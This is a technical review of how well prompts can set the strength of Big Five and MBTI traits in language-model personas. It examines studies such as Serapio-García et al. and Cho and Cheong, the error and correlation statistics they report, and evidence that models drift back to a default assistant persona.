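# Why prompts set the intensity of a language model's persona poorly, and the evidence that models fall back to a default persona

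## What it means to ask a model for a degree of a trait

A large language model can write as a cheerful shop assistant, a suspicious detective or a patient tutor. The character it writes as, including its traits, manner and values, is its persona. People usually set the persona with a prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. A trait is a dimension of a persona that can be stronger or weaker, such as extraversion. A prompt can specify only the direction of a trait, by asking for an extraverted persona, or also its degree, by asking for one that is 60% extraverted rather than 80%.

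*Fusian* (Chen and Pan, 2026), which presents a method for setting trait strength as a percentage, gives practical reasons to control the degree of a trait. A tutoring program might adjust its extraversion to a pupil's engagement, and a counselling program might shift gradually from a feeling manner to a thinking one. Whether such control works depends on how the requested intensity, which is the degree of the trait specified in the prompt, compares with the expressed intensity, which is the degree measured by a test of the model's answers or text.

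### Traits and their scores

Most experiments take their traits from the Big Five, a scheme from personality psychology that places each person somewhere along five dimensions: openness (curious, imaginative), conscientiousness (organized, reliable), extraversion (outgoing, talkative), agreeableness (kind, forgiving) and neuroticism (anxious, tense).

Some experiments use the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) instead. It has four axes, each with two named poles: extraversion and introversion, sensing and intuition, thinking and feeling, judging and perceiving. Results are usually given as a four-letter type such as ENFP, but a scorer can also report the share of points that went to each pole, so that 70% extraverted means 30% introverted. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the MBTI out of its benchmark because researchers rarely use it and dispute its validity.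 These objections matter less for a test of control, because an MBTI percentage still provides a target and a measured value. However, a failure on one axis may be partly due to flaws in the axis itself.

The most common tool for measuring a trait is the self-report questionnaire, in which the model rates statements about itself. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced one in which the model reads a statement such as "You love to help others" and picks one of five options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The options score from 5 points down to 1, or from 1 up to 5 if agreement indicates less of the trait. The trait score is the average over all the statements for that trait.

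A model can score near the middle of such a scale because it agreed with every statement, not because it showed the trait mildly. Li and colleagues gave Llama3-8b, a small open model, a long description of an extraverted person, and its extraversion score was 3.50 with a standard deviation of 1.94. The model probably agreed strongly with all eight extraversion statements in their questionnaire. Three of those statements count in reverse, so strong agreement with all eight would earn five 5s and three 1s, which have the same mean and standard deviation as the reported score.

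More generally, "trait" may not be the right word. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list six things that psychologists expect of a human trait: it is internal, is stable over time, is consistent across situations, marks differences between individuals, influences behaviour, and summarizes that behaviour usefully. They find that language models don't fully meet any of these criteria. An experiment on intensity can go ahead without settling this question, because it needs only a request and a measurement. But its results hold for a particular combination of model, prompt and test, and may not carry over to another test.

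### The default persona

A chat model with no assigned persona still speaks as a character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) starts from the view that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. On this view, post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, then draws out and refines one of those characters, the assistant, which is the model's default persona.

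The default persona's profile is fairly well known. In a literature review, Zierahn and colleagues report that models tend to score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, with mixed findings for extraversion. A person trying to make a good impression would have a similar profile. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama3-70b scored 4.89 on agreeableness and 1.50 on neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.78 and 2.90. ChatGPT was an exception in these tests, scoring 3.22 on agreeableness, below the human average.

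So a model's starting point is often far from the middle of the scale. Even a request for middling agreeableness requires a model like Llama3-70b to drop almost two points on a scale that spans four points.

### How prompts ask

The simplest prompt is a bare adjective. Jiang and colleagues used the template "You are a/an X person", and Li and colleagues used the line "You are extraverted." Such prompts can have little effect. Across the nine models Li and colleagues tested, the average extraversion score was about 3.15 with no persona and 3.02 with that line. Jiang and colleagues' template worked better on GPT-3.5, raising its extraversion score from 4.00 to 4.58.

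A prompt can specify the degree of a trait by putting an adverb before the adjective. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) defines nine levels of a trait this way, from "extremely" low, through "very" low, "a bit" low and neutral, to "extremely" high. Its prompt for slightly low extraversion begins "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent".

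A prompt can also state the degree as a number. Chen and Pan's experiment uses the wording "You are 70% Extraverted". In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) define the trait, describe the behaviour that goes with it, and then assign it a value on a scale of up to 10, 25, 50 or 100.

A prompt can describe a person who has the trait instead of using a single adjective. The best-known method is Personality Prompting, or P², from Jiang and colleagues. The experimenter starts with the bare-adjective prompt, then takes keywords for the trait from psychological studies; for the low end of a trait, a language model supplies the antonyms. The model under test then uses the keywords to write a short description of a person who has the trait, and this description becomes the prompt. Li and colleagues used the same procedure to produce a description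 that opens "You are an extraverted person, marked by your active lifestyle, assertive nature". On GPT-3.5, P² raised openness, agreeableness and neuroticism more than the bare adjective did, but had almost no further effect on conscientiousness and extraversion, which the adjective alone had already pushed high.

Finally, a prompt can state an identity outright. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who are not the team that invented P², gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) covering all five traits at once. The example on their conference slides starts "You are a character who is introverted, antagonistic, conscientious" and then covers emotional stability and openness. The models' questionnaire scores differed in the assigned direction on all five traits, with large effects.

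P² and the PersonaLLM prompt each offer only two settings per trait, high and low, so *SAC* (2025), a later framework for graded control, classes P² as binary. The good results of both prompts are therefore evidence only about a trait's direction. Chen and Pan had to add percentages to both prompts to test them on degree.

### How a request can miss

A model can shift a trait in the right direction but still miss the requested level in several ways, which need different remedies.

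A model can compress the range, so that its scores rise with the requested level but stay within a narrow band. When Serapio-García and colleagues asked Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, for the lowest of nine levels of extraversion, its median score was 2.32 on a scale from 1 to 5. For the highest level, the median was 3.10, a difference of about a fifth of the scale's range.

Level confusion occurs when requests for two different levels of a trait produce indistinguishable scores, or when the higher request produces the lower score. For example, a model might treat requests for 60% and 80% extraversion simply as "extraverted".

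With a constant offset, every level comes out too high or too low by the same amount. For example, a request for 40 gives 60, and a request for 60 gives 80. This is the least harmful failure, because a developer who knows the offset can subtract it from the request. Level confusion can't be corrected this way, and compression can be corrected only partly, because no request produces a level outside the band.

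Prompts sometimes fail to produce a requested level at all, typically when it is among those furthest from the default persona. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, found that prompts had limited success in producing high psychopathy or low conscientiousness. High neuroticism is also hard to produce. On GPT-3.5, the bare-adjective prompt for it gave a score of 2.83, lower than the 3.12 the model scored with no persona, and P² reached only 3.75, though it raised every other trait above 4.5. Cho and Cheong had the same trouble with every method they tried, and suggest that safety training discourages models from voicing anxiety or anger. This is a conjecture, and they tested Alpaca-7B, a small model with only light post-training. A level that one prompt fails to produce may still be reachable with different wording. When GPT-4 paraphrased the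 P² prompts, one paraphrase raised GPT-3.5's neuroticism score to 4.50, but the openness prompt from the same round of paraphrasing reached only 3.67, compared with 4.54 for the original.

### Error and correlation

Three statistics recur in this literature. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between requested and expressed intensity, in points of the scale. For n requests:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |requested − expressed|

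Pearson's r measures how closely requested and expressed intensity follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Spearman's rho applies the same calculation to ranks, where the lowest value becomes 1, the next lowest 2, and so on, and tied values share their average rank. Serapio-García and colleagues chose rho for their nine levels because adverbs such as "a bit" and "very" have an order but no defined distance between them.

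Each statistic can flatter a model with poor control. The examples that follow are this reference's own arithmetic, about invented models.

If requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that scores 50 whatever the prompt asks for has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 25. An MAE of 25 can therefore occur even when the prompt has no effect on the score. A model that always scores 0 or always scores 100 has an MAE of 50, and in general a model that always scores c has an MAE of (c² + (100 − c)²)/200. Random scores, spread evenly over the same range and unrelated to the request, give an MAE of about 33, which is worse than always scoring 50. Correlation reveals the lack of control in the random model, whose r is near 0. For a model that always gives the same score, r and rho are undefined because calculating them requires dividing by a standard deviation of zero.

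In other cases, correlation overstates how many levels a model can distinguish. Suppose that a model has only three settings, and that requests for levels 1 to 9 produce the scores 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9. As ranks the scores are 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 8, 8, 8, so rho is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. Pearson's r is the same. Yet in 9 of the 36 possible pairs of levels, both levels get the same score. Even a model with only two settings, low for requests 1 to 4 and high for 5 to 9, has a rho of 0.87. A rho above 0.9 on a nine-level test is therefore good evidence that scores rise with the requested level, but weak evidence that the model has nine distinguishable levels.

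Correlation does not detect compression or offset. A model that squeezes the range from 0 to 100 evenly into the band from 40 to 60 has an r and a rho of exactly 1, and an MAE of 20. A model that overshoots every request from 0 to 80 by 20 points has the same three figures. Telling the two apart requires the scores for the lowest and highest requests, which Serapio-García and colleagues report alongside rho.

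### The senses of "collapse"

Several papers describe personas collapsing, but they mean different things by it. Costa and Vicente use "persona-model collapse" for damage to a model's ability to represent distinct characters after further training on harmful data such as insecure code, which is not discussed further here. They also note that Xiao and colleagues use "persona collapse" for too little variety in a population of simulated respondents, who might resemble one another without resembling the assistant.

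This report uses "default-persona collapse" to mean that a model's output stays at the default persona, or returns to it, whatever persona or intensity the prompt specifies. Its effect on the error depends on where the default lies. Li and colleagues measured default scores for Llama3-70b that, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, are 50 for extraversion and about 97 for agreeableness. If the model's output stayed at these defaults for every prompt, prompting would control neither trait, but the formula above would give an MAE of 25 for extraversion and about 47 for agreeableness.

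## Nine levels built from adjectives and adverbs

The best evidence that a prompt can set the degree of a trait comes from Serapio-García and colleagues. They tested five versions of PaLM, a Google language model, in a 2023 preprint. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, December 2025), covers 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 2 family. In large models, personality test scores rise steadily with the requested level, but the scores for neighbouring levels overlap. The results therefore don't support the claim in Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement, *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), that chatbot personality can be "precisely shaped".

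### The prompts

The method relies on the lexical hypothesis, the idea in personality psychology that everyday adjectives capture the main differences between people's characters. If that is right, a model trained on human language should respond to those adjectives. Serapio-García and colleagues started with 70 adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five through human ratings. They matched these to the 30 facets their questionnaire measures, which are narrower components of the five traits. Assertiveness and cheerfulness, for example, are facets of extraversion. A psychometrician then wrote adjectives for the facets that Goldberg's list missed. The final list had 104 adjectives in 52 pairs of opposites, including nine pairs for extraversion and twelve for openness.

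The adverbs that turn each pair into nine levels come from the answer scales of questionnaires. Each prompt begins "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description", and then gives a short biography of an invented person, who might keep a garden or drive a truck. The trait description follows. Built by their rule, the description for extraversion reads like this at four of the levels:

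| Level | Trait description |
|---|---|
| 1 | I'm extremely introverted, extremely unenergetic, extremely silent, extremely timid, extremely inactive, extremely unassertive, and extremely unadventurous. |
| 5 | I'm neither introverted nor extraverted, neither unenergetic nor energetic, neither silent nor talkative, neither timid nor bold, neither inactive nor active, neither unassertive nor assertive, and neither unadventurous nor adventurous. |
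| 6 | I'm a bit extraverted, a bit energetic, a bit talkative, a bit bold, a bit active, a bit assertive, and a bit adventurous. |
| 9 | I'm extremely extraverted, extremely energetic, extremely talkative, extremely bold, extremely active, extremely assertive, and extremely adventurous. |

Levels 6, 7 and 8 use the same seven adjectives and differ only in the adverb. Level 6 puts "a bit" before each adjective, level 7 uses no adverb, and level 8 uses "very".

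### From ratings to trait scores

The questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO, a public-domain test with 300 statements, 60 for each trait. The model rated each statement from 1 to 5 without seeing its other answers. In most of the PaLM experiments, the researchers recorded the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write out an answer.

Nine levels of five traits make 45 trait descriptions. The researchers paired each with 50 biographies, which gave 2,250 prompts, and gave the model the whole questionnaire with each prompt. Each trait has 450 scores per model, 50 at each level. The biographies make the scores vary within each level, as they would among 50 people with similar personalities.

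Before trying to change any trait, the researchers gave each model a second Big Five questionnaire to check that its scores were consistent. For GPT-4o and for Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest PaLM model, scores for the same trait on the two tests had an average correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.28 for Mistral 7B Instruct and close to zero for the six models without post-training, so those six models' answers carried almost no information about a trait. Agreement between two questionnaires is still limited evidence, because both were designed for people, and Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, consider it unclear whether such tests apply to language models at all.

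### Results for one trait at a time

The table covers the twelve post-trained models. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. "Distance" is the median score for the highest request minus the median for the lowest, averaged over the five traits. The largest possible distance is 4.

| Model | Rho, extraversion | Rho, neuroticism | Distance, one trait requested | Distance, all five requested |
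|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.15 | 2.18 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | – |
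| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.94 | 0.87 | 2.56 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.81 | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3.54 | 2.52 |

Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that adverbs from rating scales can set a target level for each trait, "achieving granularity of up to nine levels". They also stress that the scores cover nearly the whole scale. They report medians in the low 1.10s when prompts requested the lowest level of a trait and between 4.22 and 4.78 when prompts requested the highest. The upper figures match those for Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a PaLM model trained on more text than the other 62B model. But its medians at the lowest level run from 1.15 for extraversion to 1.59 for conscientiousness, so they somewhat overstate how low its scores went. Flan-PaLM 540B covered more of the scale, from 1.07 to 4.98 for extraversion and from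 1.12 to 5.00 for conscientiousness.

Model size affected the distance much more than the correlation. Between the 8B and 540B versions of Flan-PaLM, rho for extraversion rose only from 0.96 to 0.97, but the distance for that trait grew from 2.45 points to 3.91. The smaller model put the levels in nearly the same order but within a narrower range. In the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, the median neuroticism score was 2.97 when the prompt asked for extremely low neuroticism and 3.50 when it asked for extremely high, a range of about half a point for all nine levels.

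A large model can also fall short on a single trait. GPT-4o mini had a rho of 0.97 for openness, yet its median score when prompted to be "extremely" open was 3.38, not far above the middle of the scale. The same prompts produced medians of 4.42 in GPT-4o and 4.78 in Flan-PaLM 540B. A developer who wants a score of 4 therefore has to test which level produces it, and test again after changing models.

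Requests to change one trait mostly had little effect on the others. In Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, the median for openness stayed near 3.00 while the prompts varied the other four traits. Neuroticism, however, fell steadily as the requested conscientiousness rose. People who score higher on conscientiousness also tend to score lower on neuroticism, so we might expect a realistic persona to show this side effect. It is still a problem for a developer who wants to change only one of the two traits.

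### Telling levels 6, 7 and 8 apart

The results tables list medians only for levels 1 and 9. The seven levels in between appear as curves in a plot for Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, where the median for conscientiousness rises at every step from 1 to 9. Readers have to work out from rho how much the scores at adjacent levels, such as 6, 7 and 8, overlap.

With 50 scores at each of nine levels, rho is about 0.99 when every score at one level is below every score at the next. It falls short of 1 because the 50 requests at each level are tied on level. If levels 6, 7 and 8 produced the same mix of scores and all the other levels stayed perfectly separated, rho would still be 0.96. GPT-4o's rho for agreeableness is 0.96 and Flan-PaLM 540B's is 0.94, so either model's scores for those three levels could be completely mixed. Flan-PaLMChilla 62B reached 0.98 on all five traits, which is too high for three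 levels to have merged this way unless many scores are exactly equal. But rho could still be 0.98 if two separate pairs of neighbouring levels merged completely.

Complete merging is an extreme case. A more natural assumption is that the levels are equally far apart and that the scores at each level spread equally around their average. Rho then determines how often a randomly chosen score from level 7 will exceed one from level 6, where 50% would mean that the two levels are indistinguishable:

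| Rho | Higher request gives the higher score |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | about 91% of the time |
| 0.97 | about 86% |
| 0.94 | about 78% |
| 0.80 | about 64% |

For extraversion in Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, the average gap between neighbouring levels is 0.45 points, and on this assumption the scores at each level have a standard deviation of about 0.23. Mistral 7B Instruct has an average gap of only 0.10 points and a rho of 0.80, so its neighbouring levels overlap heavily.

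The real gaps between levels are unlikely to be equal. Going from "neither introverted nor extraverted" to "a bit extraverted" adds a trait to the description, while going from "extraverted" to "very extraverted" only strengthens one already there, so the upper levels could be closer together than average. Scores also have less room to rise near the top of the scale. Flan-PaLM 540B's median of 5.00 for extremely high conscientiousness means that at least half of the 50 biographies received the maximum rating on all 60 statements.

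However, some of the overlap comes from the biographies, which can raise or lower a score whatever level is requested. A developer who keeps one biography fixed may see less overlap between levels. For the larger models, levels 6, 7 and 8 appear to be ordered on average, but it is often impossible to tell from a single questionnaire score which of the three the prompt requested.

### Setting five traits at once

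A realistic persona has all five traits, so the researchers requested an extremely low or extremely high level of each trait in every possible combination. They paired the resulting 32 profiles with the same 50 biographies.

Control weakened in every model with a figure in the table. In GPT-4o the average distance fell from 3.54 points to 2.52, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2.46 to 0.98. The table omits the two Mistral-family models because the preprint's trait-by-trait figures for them duplicate those of two Llama models and do not match the averages printed below.

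Some traits could no longer be pushed to one end of their range when the prompt set all five traits at once. Llama 2-Chat 13B had a median neuroticism score of 1.70 when the prompt asked only for extremely low neuroticism, but 3.79, well into the upper half of the scale, when the prompt also set the other four traits. Half of these combined prompts made the persona extremely disagreeable, and half made it extremely introverted. Those descriptions could include adjectives such as "unfriendly" and "gloomy", which the model may have treated as signs of distress. The preprint does not test this explanation, but it suggests a similar one for openness, the hardest trait to change in most of the PaLM models. The vocabulary for openness may overlap with that of other traits.

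Extraversion was the easiest trait to shift. Flan-PaLM 62B moved it by 3.44 points, more than the 540B model did, even with all five traits in the prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that people understand and write about extraversion more than the other traits, so even a smaller model is trained on plenty of examples.

This experiment used only levels 1 and 9, so it gives no evidence that a prompt can make a persona slightly extraverted, very agreeable and moderately anxious at the same time. Most practical uses would need a combination like this.

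### Written posts

To see whether the levels carried over to ordinary writing, the researchers kept the 2,250 descriptions but replaced the questionnaire with an instruction to write social media status updates as the person described. They chose this task partly because a model would be less likely to copy adjectives from the prompt into a post than into a more standard autobiography. They requested 100 updates per prompt from Flan-PaLM 540B, or 225,000 in all. Apply Magic Sauce, a tool trained on volunteers' posts and questionnaire results, then estimated the writer's personality from each set of updates.

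The extremes were easy to recognize. Under one prompt for extremely low agreeableness, the model wrote "I hate people" over and over. Under one for extremely high neuroticism, the supposed writer worried about drowning in the bath. Across all nine levels, however, the estimated traits followed the requests much less closely than the questionnaire scores did:

| Trait | Rho, questionnaire | Rho, written posts |
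|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Extraversion | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Neuroticism | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Openness | 0.96 | 0.47 |

If the levels are again equally spaced, a rho of 0.77 means that the higher of two neighbouring requests gives the higher estimate about 63% of the time. For openness the figure is about 56%, barely better than chance. Some of this loss must come from the prediction tool, which makes errors and was trained on people's posts rather than a model's, though the experiment can't show how much. But a user who reads a handful of posts has less text to judge from than the tool had, so would probably find neighbouring levels at least as hard to tell apart.

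Serapio-García and colleagues instead emphasize that Flan-PaLM 540B's questionnaire scores predicted the personality estimated from its posts better than people's questionnaire scores predict the personality estimated from theirs. They take this as evidence that the questionnaire measures something that also shapes the model's writing. But the comparison favours the model in two ways. The prompts used the same adjectives for both tasks. About a fifth of the prompts also asked for an extreme level of some trait, which few people in an ordinary sample have. Including these extremes widens the range of scores and so tends to raise the correlation.

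### Shared vocabulary and older models

The near-perfect questionnaire correlations may have a simpler explanation than a well-formed persona. The researchers chose the adjectives to match the facets the questionnaire measures, so the prompt and the test describe the same traits in similar words. A model told it is "extremely cooperative" may then have to rate the statement "I value cooperation over competition". It can answer correctly by recognizing a near-synonym and matching its rating to the strength of the adverb.

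That shortcut can't explain the whole result, because each statement has only five possible answers, so nine distinct averages require the model to vary its ratings across the 60 statements. The posts also followed the requests to a fair degree, even though the model had no rating scale to copy the wording onto. Still, the drop from 0.96 to 0.47 for openness would be expected if part of the questionnaire result came from matching words. A stronger test would describe the persona through events in its life, without trait adjectives, and check whether the nine levels still appeared.

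The newest models in the study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced them several times. Larger models in the PaLM and Llama 2 families separated the levels better than smaller ones, which gives some reason to expect that current models would do better still. But the models within each family had similar post-training, while newer models differ in post-training as well as size. If newer post-training ties models more firmly to the default persona, the levels furthest from it could be harder to reach than they were for GPT-4o.

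## Trait scores written into the prompt as numbers

Unlike adverbs, numbers specify how far apart two levels are, so 80 out of 100 is as far above 60 as 60 is above 40. Cho and Cheong (2025) and *SAC* (2025) both conclude that numbers in a prompt control how strongly a model expresses a trait. In most of their tests, questionnaire scores rise with the number. But the errors Cho and Cheong report show that the scores are far from the requested values, and a model could do well on the *SAC* test by repeating a number it had just read.

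### One trait at a time

Cho and Cheong call their method Big5-Scaler. Its "simple" prompt describes each Big Five trait in a sentence and then gives a score, as in "Your extraversion score is 70 out of 100." The "specific" prompt does the same for the traits' 30 facets, such as warmth and assertiveness. The "simspec" prompt combines the two and contains 35 scores.

The paper tested the prompts on three open models, Llama3-8B, Phi4-14B and Mistral-25B. Each run varied one trait's score in steps of 10 and held the other four traits at 50. The paper lists ten levels, from 0 to 90, but its p-values are consistent with eleven, so the scores probably went up to 100. At each level, the model answered two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the IPIP-NEO-120.

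Across three models, three prompts, five traits and two questionnaires, there are 90 correlations between the requested and measured scores, and 74 of them are above 0.85. For Mistral and Phi4, 56 of the 60 correlations are above 0.85, and the lowest is 0.815.

Most of the exceptions come from Llama3-8B. With the simple prompt, its openness score on the IPIP-NEO-120 correlated at −0.235 with the requested number. With the specific prompt, the correlation was 0.893 for openness but dropped to 0.032 for conscientiousness. Cho and Cheong infer from Llama's openness scores that detailed descriptions help a model adjust a trait. The conscientiousness result is evidence against this, as are the results for Phi4, where the simple prompt gave the highest correlation in nine of ten comparisons.

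Each correlation rests on only eleven questionnaire scores. An r of 0.90 from so few points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.65 and 0.97, so small differences in r between prompts mean little. For the same reason, Llama's r of −0.235 shows only that the number in the prompt had no detectable effect, not that the model reversed the request.

Neuroticism, which many prompts fail to raise, was among the traits that followed the number in the prompt most closely. On the IPIP-NEO-120, all nine of its correlations were above 0.93. Cho and Cheong separately tested maximum scores on an older model, Alpaca-7B. When the simple prompt set its neuroticism to 100 out of 100, it scored 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, lower than the 3.01 it scored with no persona. Cho and Cheong suggest that safety training holds neuroticism down, but that doesn't explain this contrast well, because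 Alpaca-7B had the lightest post-training of the four models. The high correlations also don't show whether the other three models reached the top of the neuroticism scale or only moved a little in the right direction.

### The distance from the requested score

Zhou, Yao and colleagues address this gap in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*. They propose separate measures of the range of intensities a model covers, its calibration (whether a request for 70 produces an intensity of 70) and its consistency.

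In a second experiment relevant to calibration, Cho and Cheong drew random scores for all five traits, with 50 profiles for each combination of model, prompt and scale. They converted the requested scores and the questionnaire results to a range of 0 to 100 and compared them. They report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap between requested and measured scores. Large misses count for more in the RMSE than in the mean absolute error.

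Cho and Cheong repeated this for each of their four scales. The table shows the prompt with the lowest error at scale 10 for each model, then the average over all nine pairs of model and prompt. The last row gives the error of an imaginary model that ignores the prompt and always scores in the middle, assuming Cho and Cheong drew the requested scores evenly from the whole scale.

| | Out of 10 | Out of 25 | Out of 50 | Out of 100 |
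|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-14B, simple prompt | 20.9 | 24.4 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| Mistral-25B, simple prompt | 25.8 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 28.5 |
| Llama3-8B, specific prompt | 29.6 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 30.1 |
| Average of all nine pairs | 28.3 | 30.8 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Always mid-scale | 31.6 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 29.2 |

Cho and Cheong conclude that models interpret small scales more reliably. Scores out of 10 gave a lower error than scores out of 100 in seven of the nine pairs, and for Phi4 with the simple prompt the difference was six points. But the error doesn't grow steadily with the scale. A scale of 50 did almost as well as a scale of 10, and a scale of 25 did worst. A scale of 25 might be harder for a model to interpret because ratings out of 25 are rare in ordinary writing, but rarity doesn't explain why a scale of 100 gave a higher error than a scale of 50, which is much less common. Scores out of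 10 seem a sensible choice for these models, though nobody has tested why they work better.

More important for the question of control, the average prompt on the 100-point scale did slightly worse than a model that ignored the prompt (last row). On the 10-point scale, every prompt did better than that model, though most by only two or three points. Phi4 with the simple prompt beat it by clearly more, but its error of 20.9 is still about what a model would get if it put every request in the right order yet squeezed the whole scale into its middle third.

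With the simple prompt and scores out of 100, Phi4's correlations on the IPIP-NEO-120 ran from 0.940 to 0.990, but its error on that questionnaire was 28.6 points. Compression must account for part of this error, and a constant offset may account for more. The correlation test also held four traits at 50, whereas the error test varied all five. Serapio-García and colleagues found that control weakened when a prompt set five traits together, and the same may have happened here.

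The error also depended heavily on the questionnaire. It was lower on the BFI than on the IPIP-NEO-120 in all 36 settings, although both are designed to measure the same five traits. For Mistral, with the specific prompt and scores out of 25, the error was 25.7 on the BFI and 39.4 on the IPIP-NEO-120. A developer who calibrated the prompt on one questionnaire couldn't rely on that calibration for the other.

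### Conversations between two personas

Cho and Cheong then looked for the traits in dialogue. They gave two copies of a model different random profiles, with trait scores out of 10, and had them talk for 20 turns about a topic such as travel, music or anxiety. Three LLM judges (language models used to evaluate text) then decided which speaker showed more of a given trait or whether the two were similar. Random guessing among these three answers would be right 33.3% of the time.

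| Model | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 35.4% |
| Phi4-14B | 39.4% | 43.2% | 39.4% |
| Mistral-25B | 45.6% | 47.0% | 47.4% |

Cho and Cheong describe these results as substantially above chance and as evidence that the method "reliably induces distinguishable personality traits". In every case, the judges did better than chance but were wrong more often than right, which is hard to reconcile with "reliably".

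Random profiles are sometimes nearly identical, which is an obvious defence, since nobody could be expected to notice whether a speaker has an extraversion of 6 or 7. But if the scores were drawn evenly from the whole numbers 0 to 10, the two speakers would differ by at least three points on a given trait in about 60% of pairs, which is a substantial difference on such a scale.

That defence explains some of the errors but not most of them. Suppose the judges could only guess on the close pairs. To reach 47.4% overall, they would have to judge about 57% of the clearly different pairs correctly, and to reach 35.4% they would need only 37%. Suppose instead, more generously, that the judges called every close pair "similar" and the scoring counted this as a mistake unless the two numbers were equal. Their accuracy on the clearly different pairs would then be about 64% in the best case and 44%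 in the worst. Judges who could see the requested traits should have done much better when one speaker had an 8 and the other a 2.

The published conversations suggest that a trait score can fail to show in the text because another trait masks it or because the model falls back to its default persona. In one conversation by Phi4, Alex has an extraversion of 6 and an agreeableness of 1, while Brian has an extraversion of 0 and an agreeableness of 8. Alex grumbles that animals are a hassle, while Brian smiles warmly and talks at length about the joy they bring. The difference in agreeableness is plain, but a judge who had to name the more extraverted speaker could easily choose Brian. In another, by Mistral, Bona has an agreeableness of 3 out of 10 but comforts an anxious friend, suggests talking to a professional and proposes breathing exercises. This is close to how a chat model with no persona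 would respond. Two conversations can't establish how often either problem occurs.

The judges may have made some of the mistakes, since two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small models from 2024. Zhou and colleagues use a better design for ranking texts by intensity. Their Elo system, borrowed from chess, rates each text using many comparisons, so one bad judgment has less influence and the ratings show how far apart two texts are.

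The model with the lowest questionnaire error also did not show its traits most clearly in conversation. With the settings used for the dialogues, Phi4 had an error of 20.9 points and Mistral 25.8, but all three judges recognized Mistral's traits more often.

Cho and Cheong also report that each persona remained consistent within a conversation, because a speaker's last remark resembled the nine before it. All three models scored 0.999 out of 1 on one of their measures, cosine similarity, so that measure can't distinguish a good persona from a poor one. A model that spoke as the default persona throughout would also be consistent.

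### Copying the scores of real people

Cho and Cheong asked 17 Korean graduate students to fill in the IPIP-NEO-120. They wrote each student's trait scores into a prompt and gave the resulting persona the same questionnaire. The RMSE between student and persona was 1.82 for Llama, 1.79 for Mistral and 1.80 for Phi4. Cho and Cheong put the error of a random profile at about 2.0, and take the models' lower errors as a sign that they partly captured the students' personalities.

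Random profiles are too easy a standard. An error of 2.0 is exactly what two independent random picks from 1 to 5 would produce, which suggests that the errors are in points of a five-point scale. A persona that scored 3 on everything would have an error of 1.41 if the students' scores were spread evenly over the five values, and a smaller error if the scores clustered around the middle, as people's trait scores usually do. If this reading of the units is right, Cho and Cheong would have come closer to the students' scores by ignoring them and giving everyone the midpoint.

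A newer, larger comparison found somewhat better results for a stronger model. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral the Big Five scores of real Facebook users and had the models answer a 60-item questionnaire as those users. GPT-4's answers matched the scores most consistently, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. The models did worse when given a user's posts instead of scores. For people with very high or very low scores, they often stayed near the centre of the scale, or did well at one end and badly at the other. Di Cursi and colleagues report the error separately for low, middle and high scorers because an average over everyone can hide a model that always answers as a typical person.

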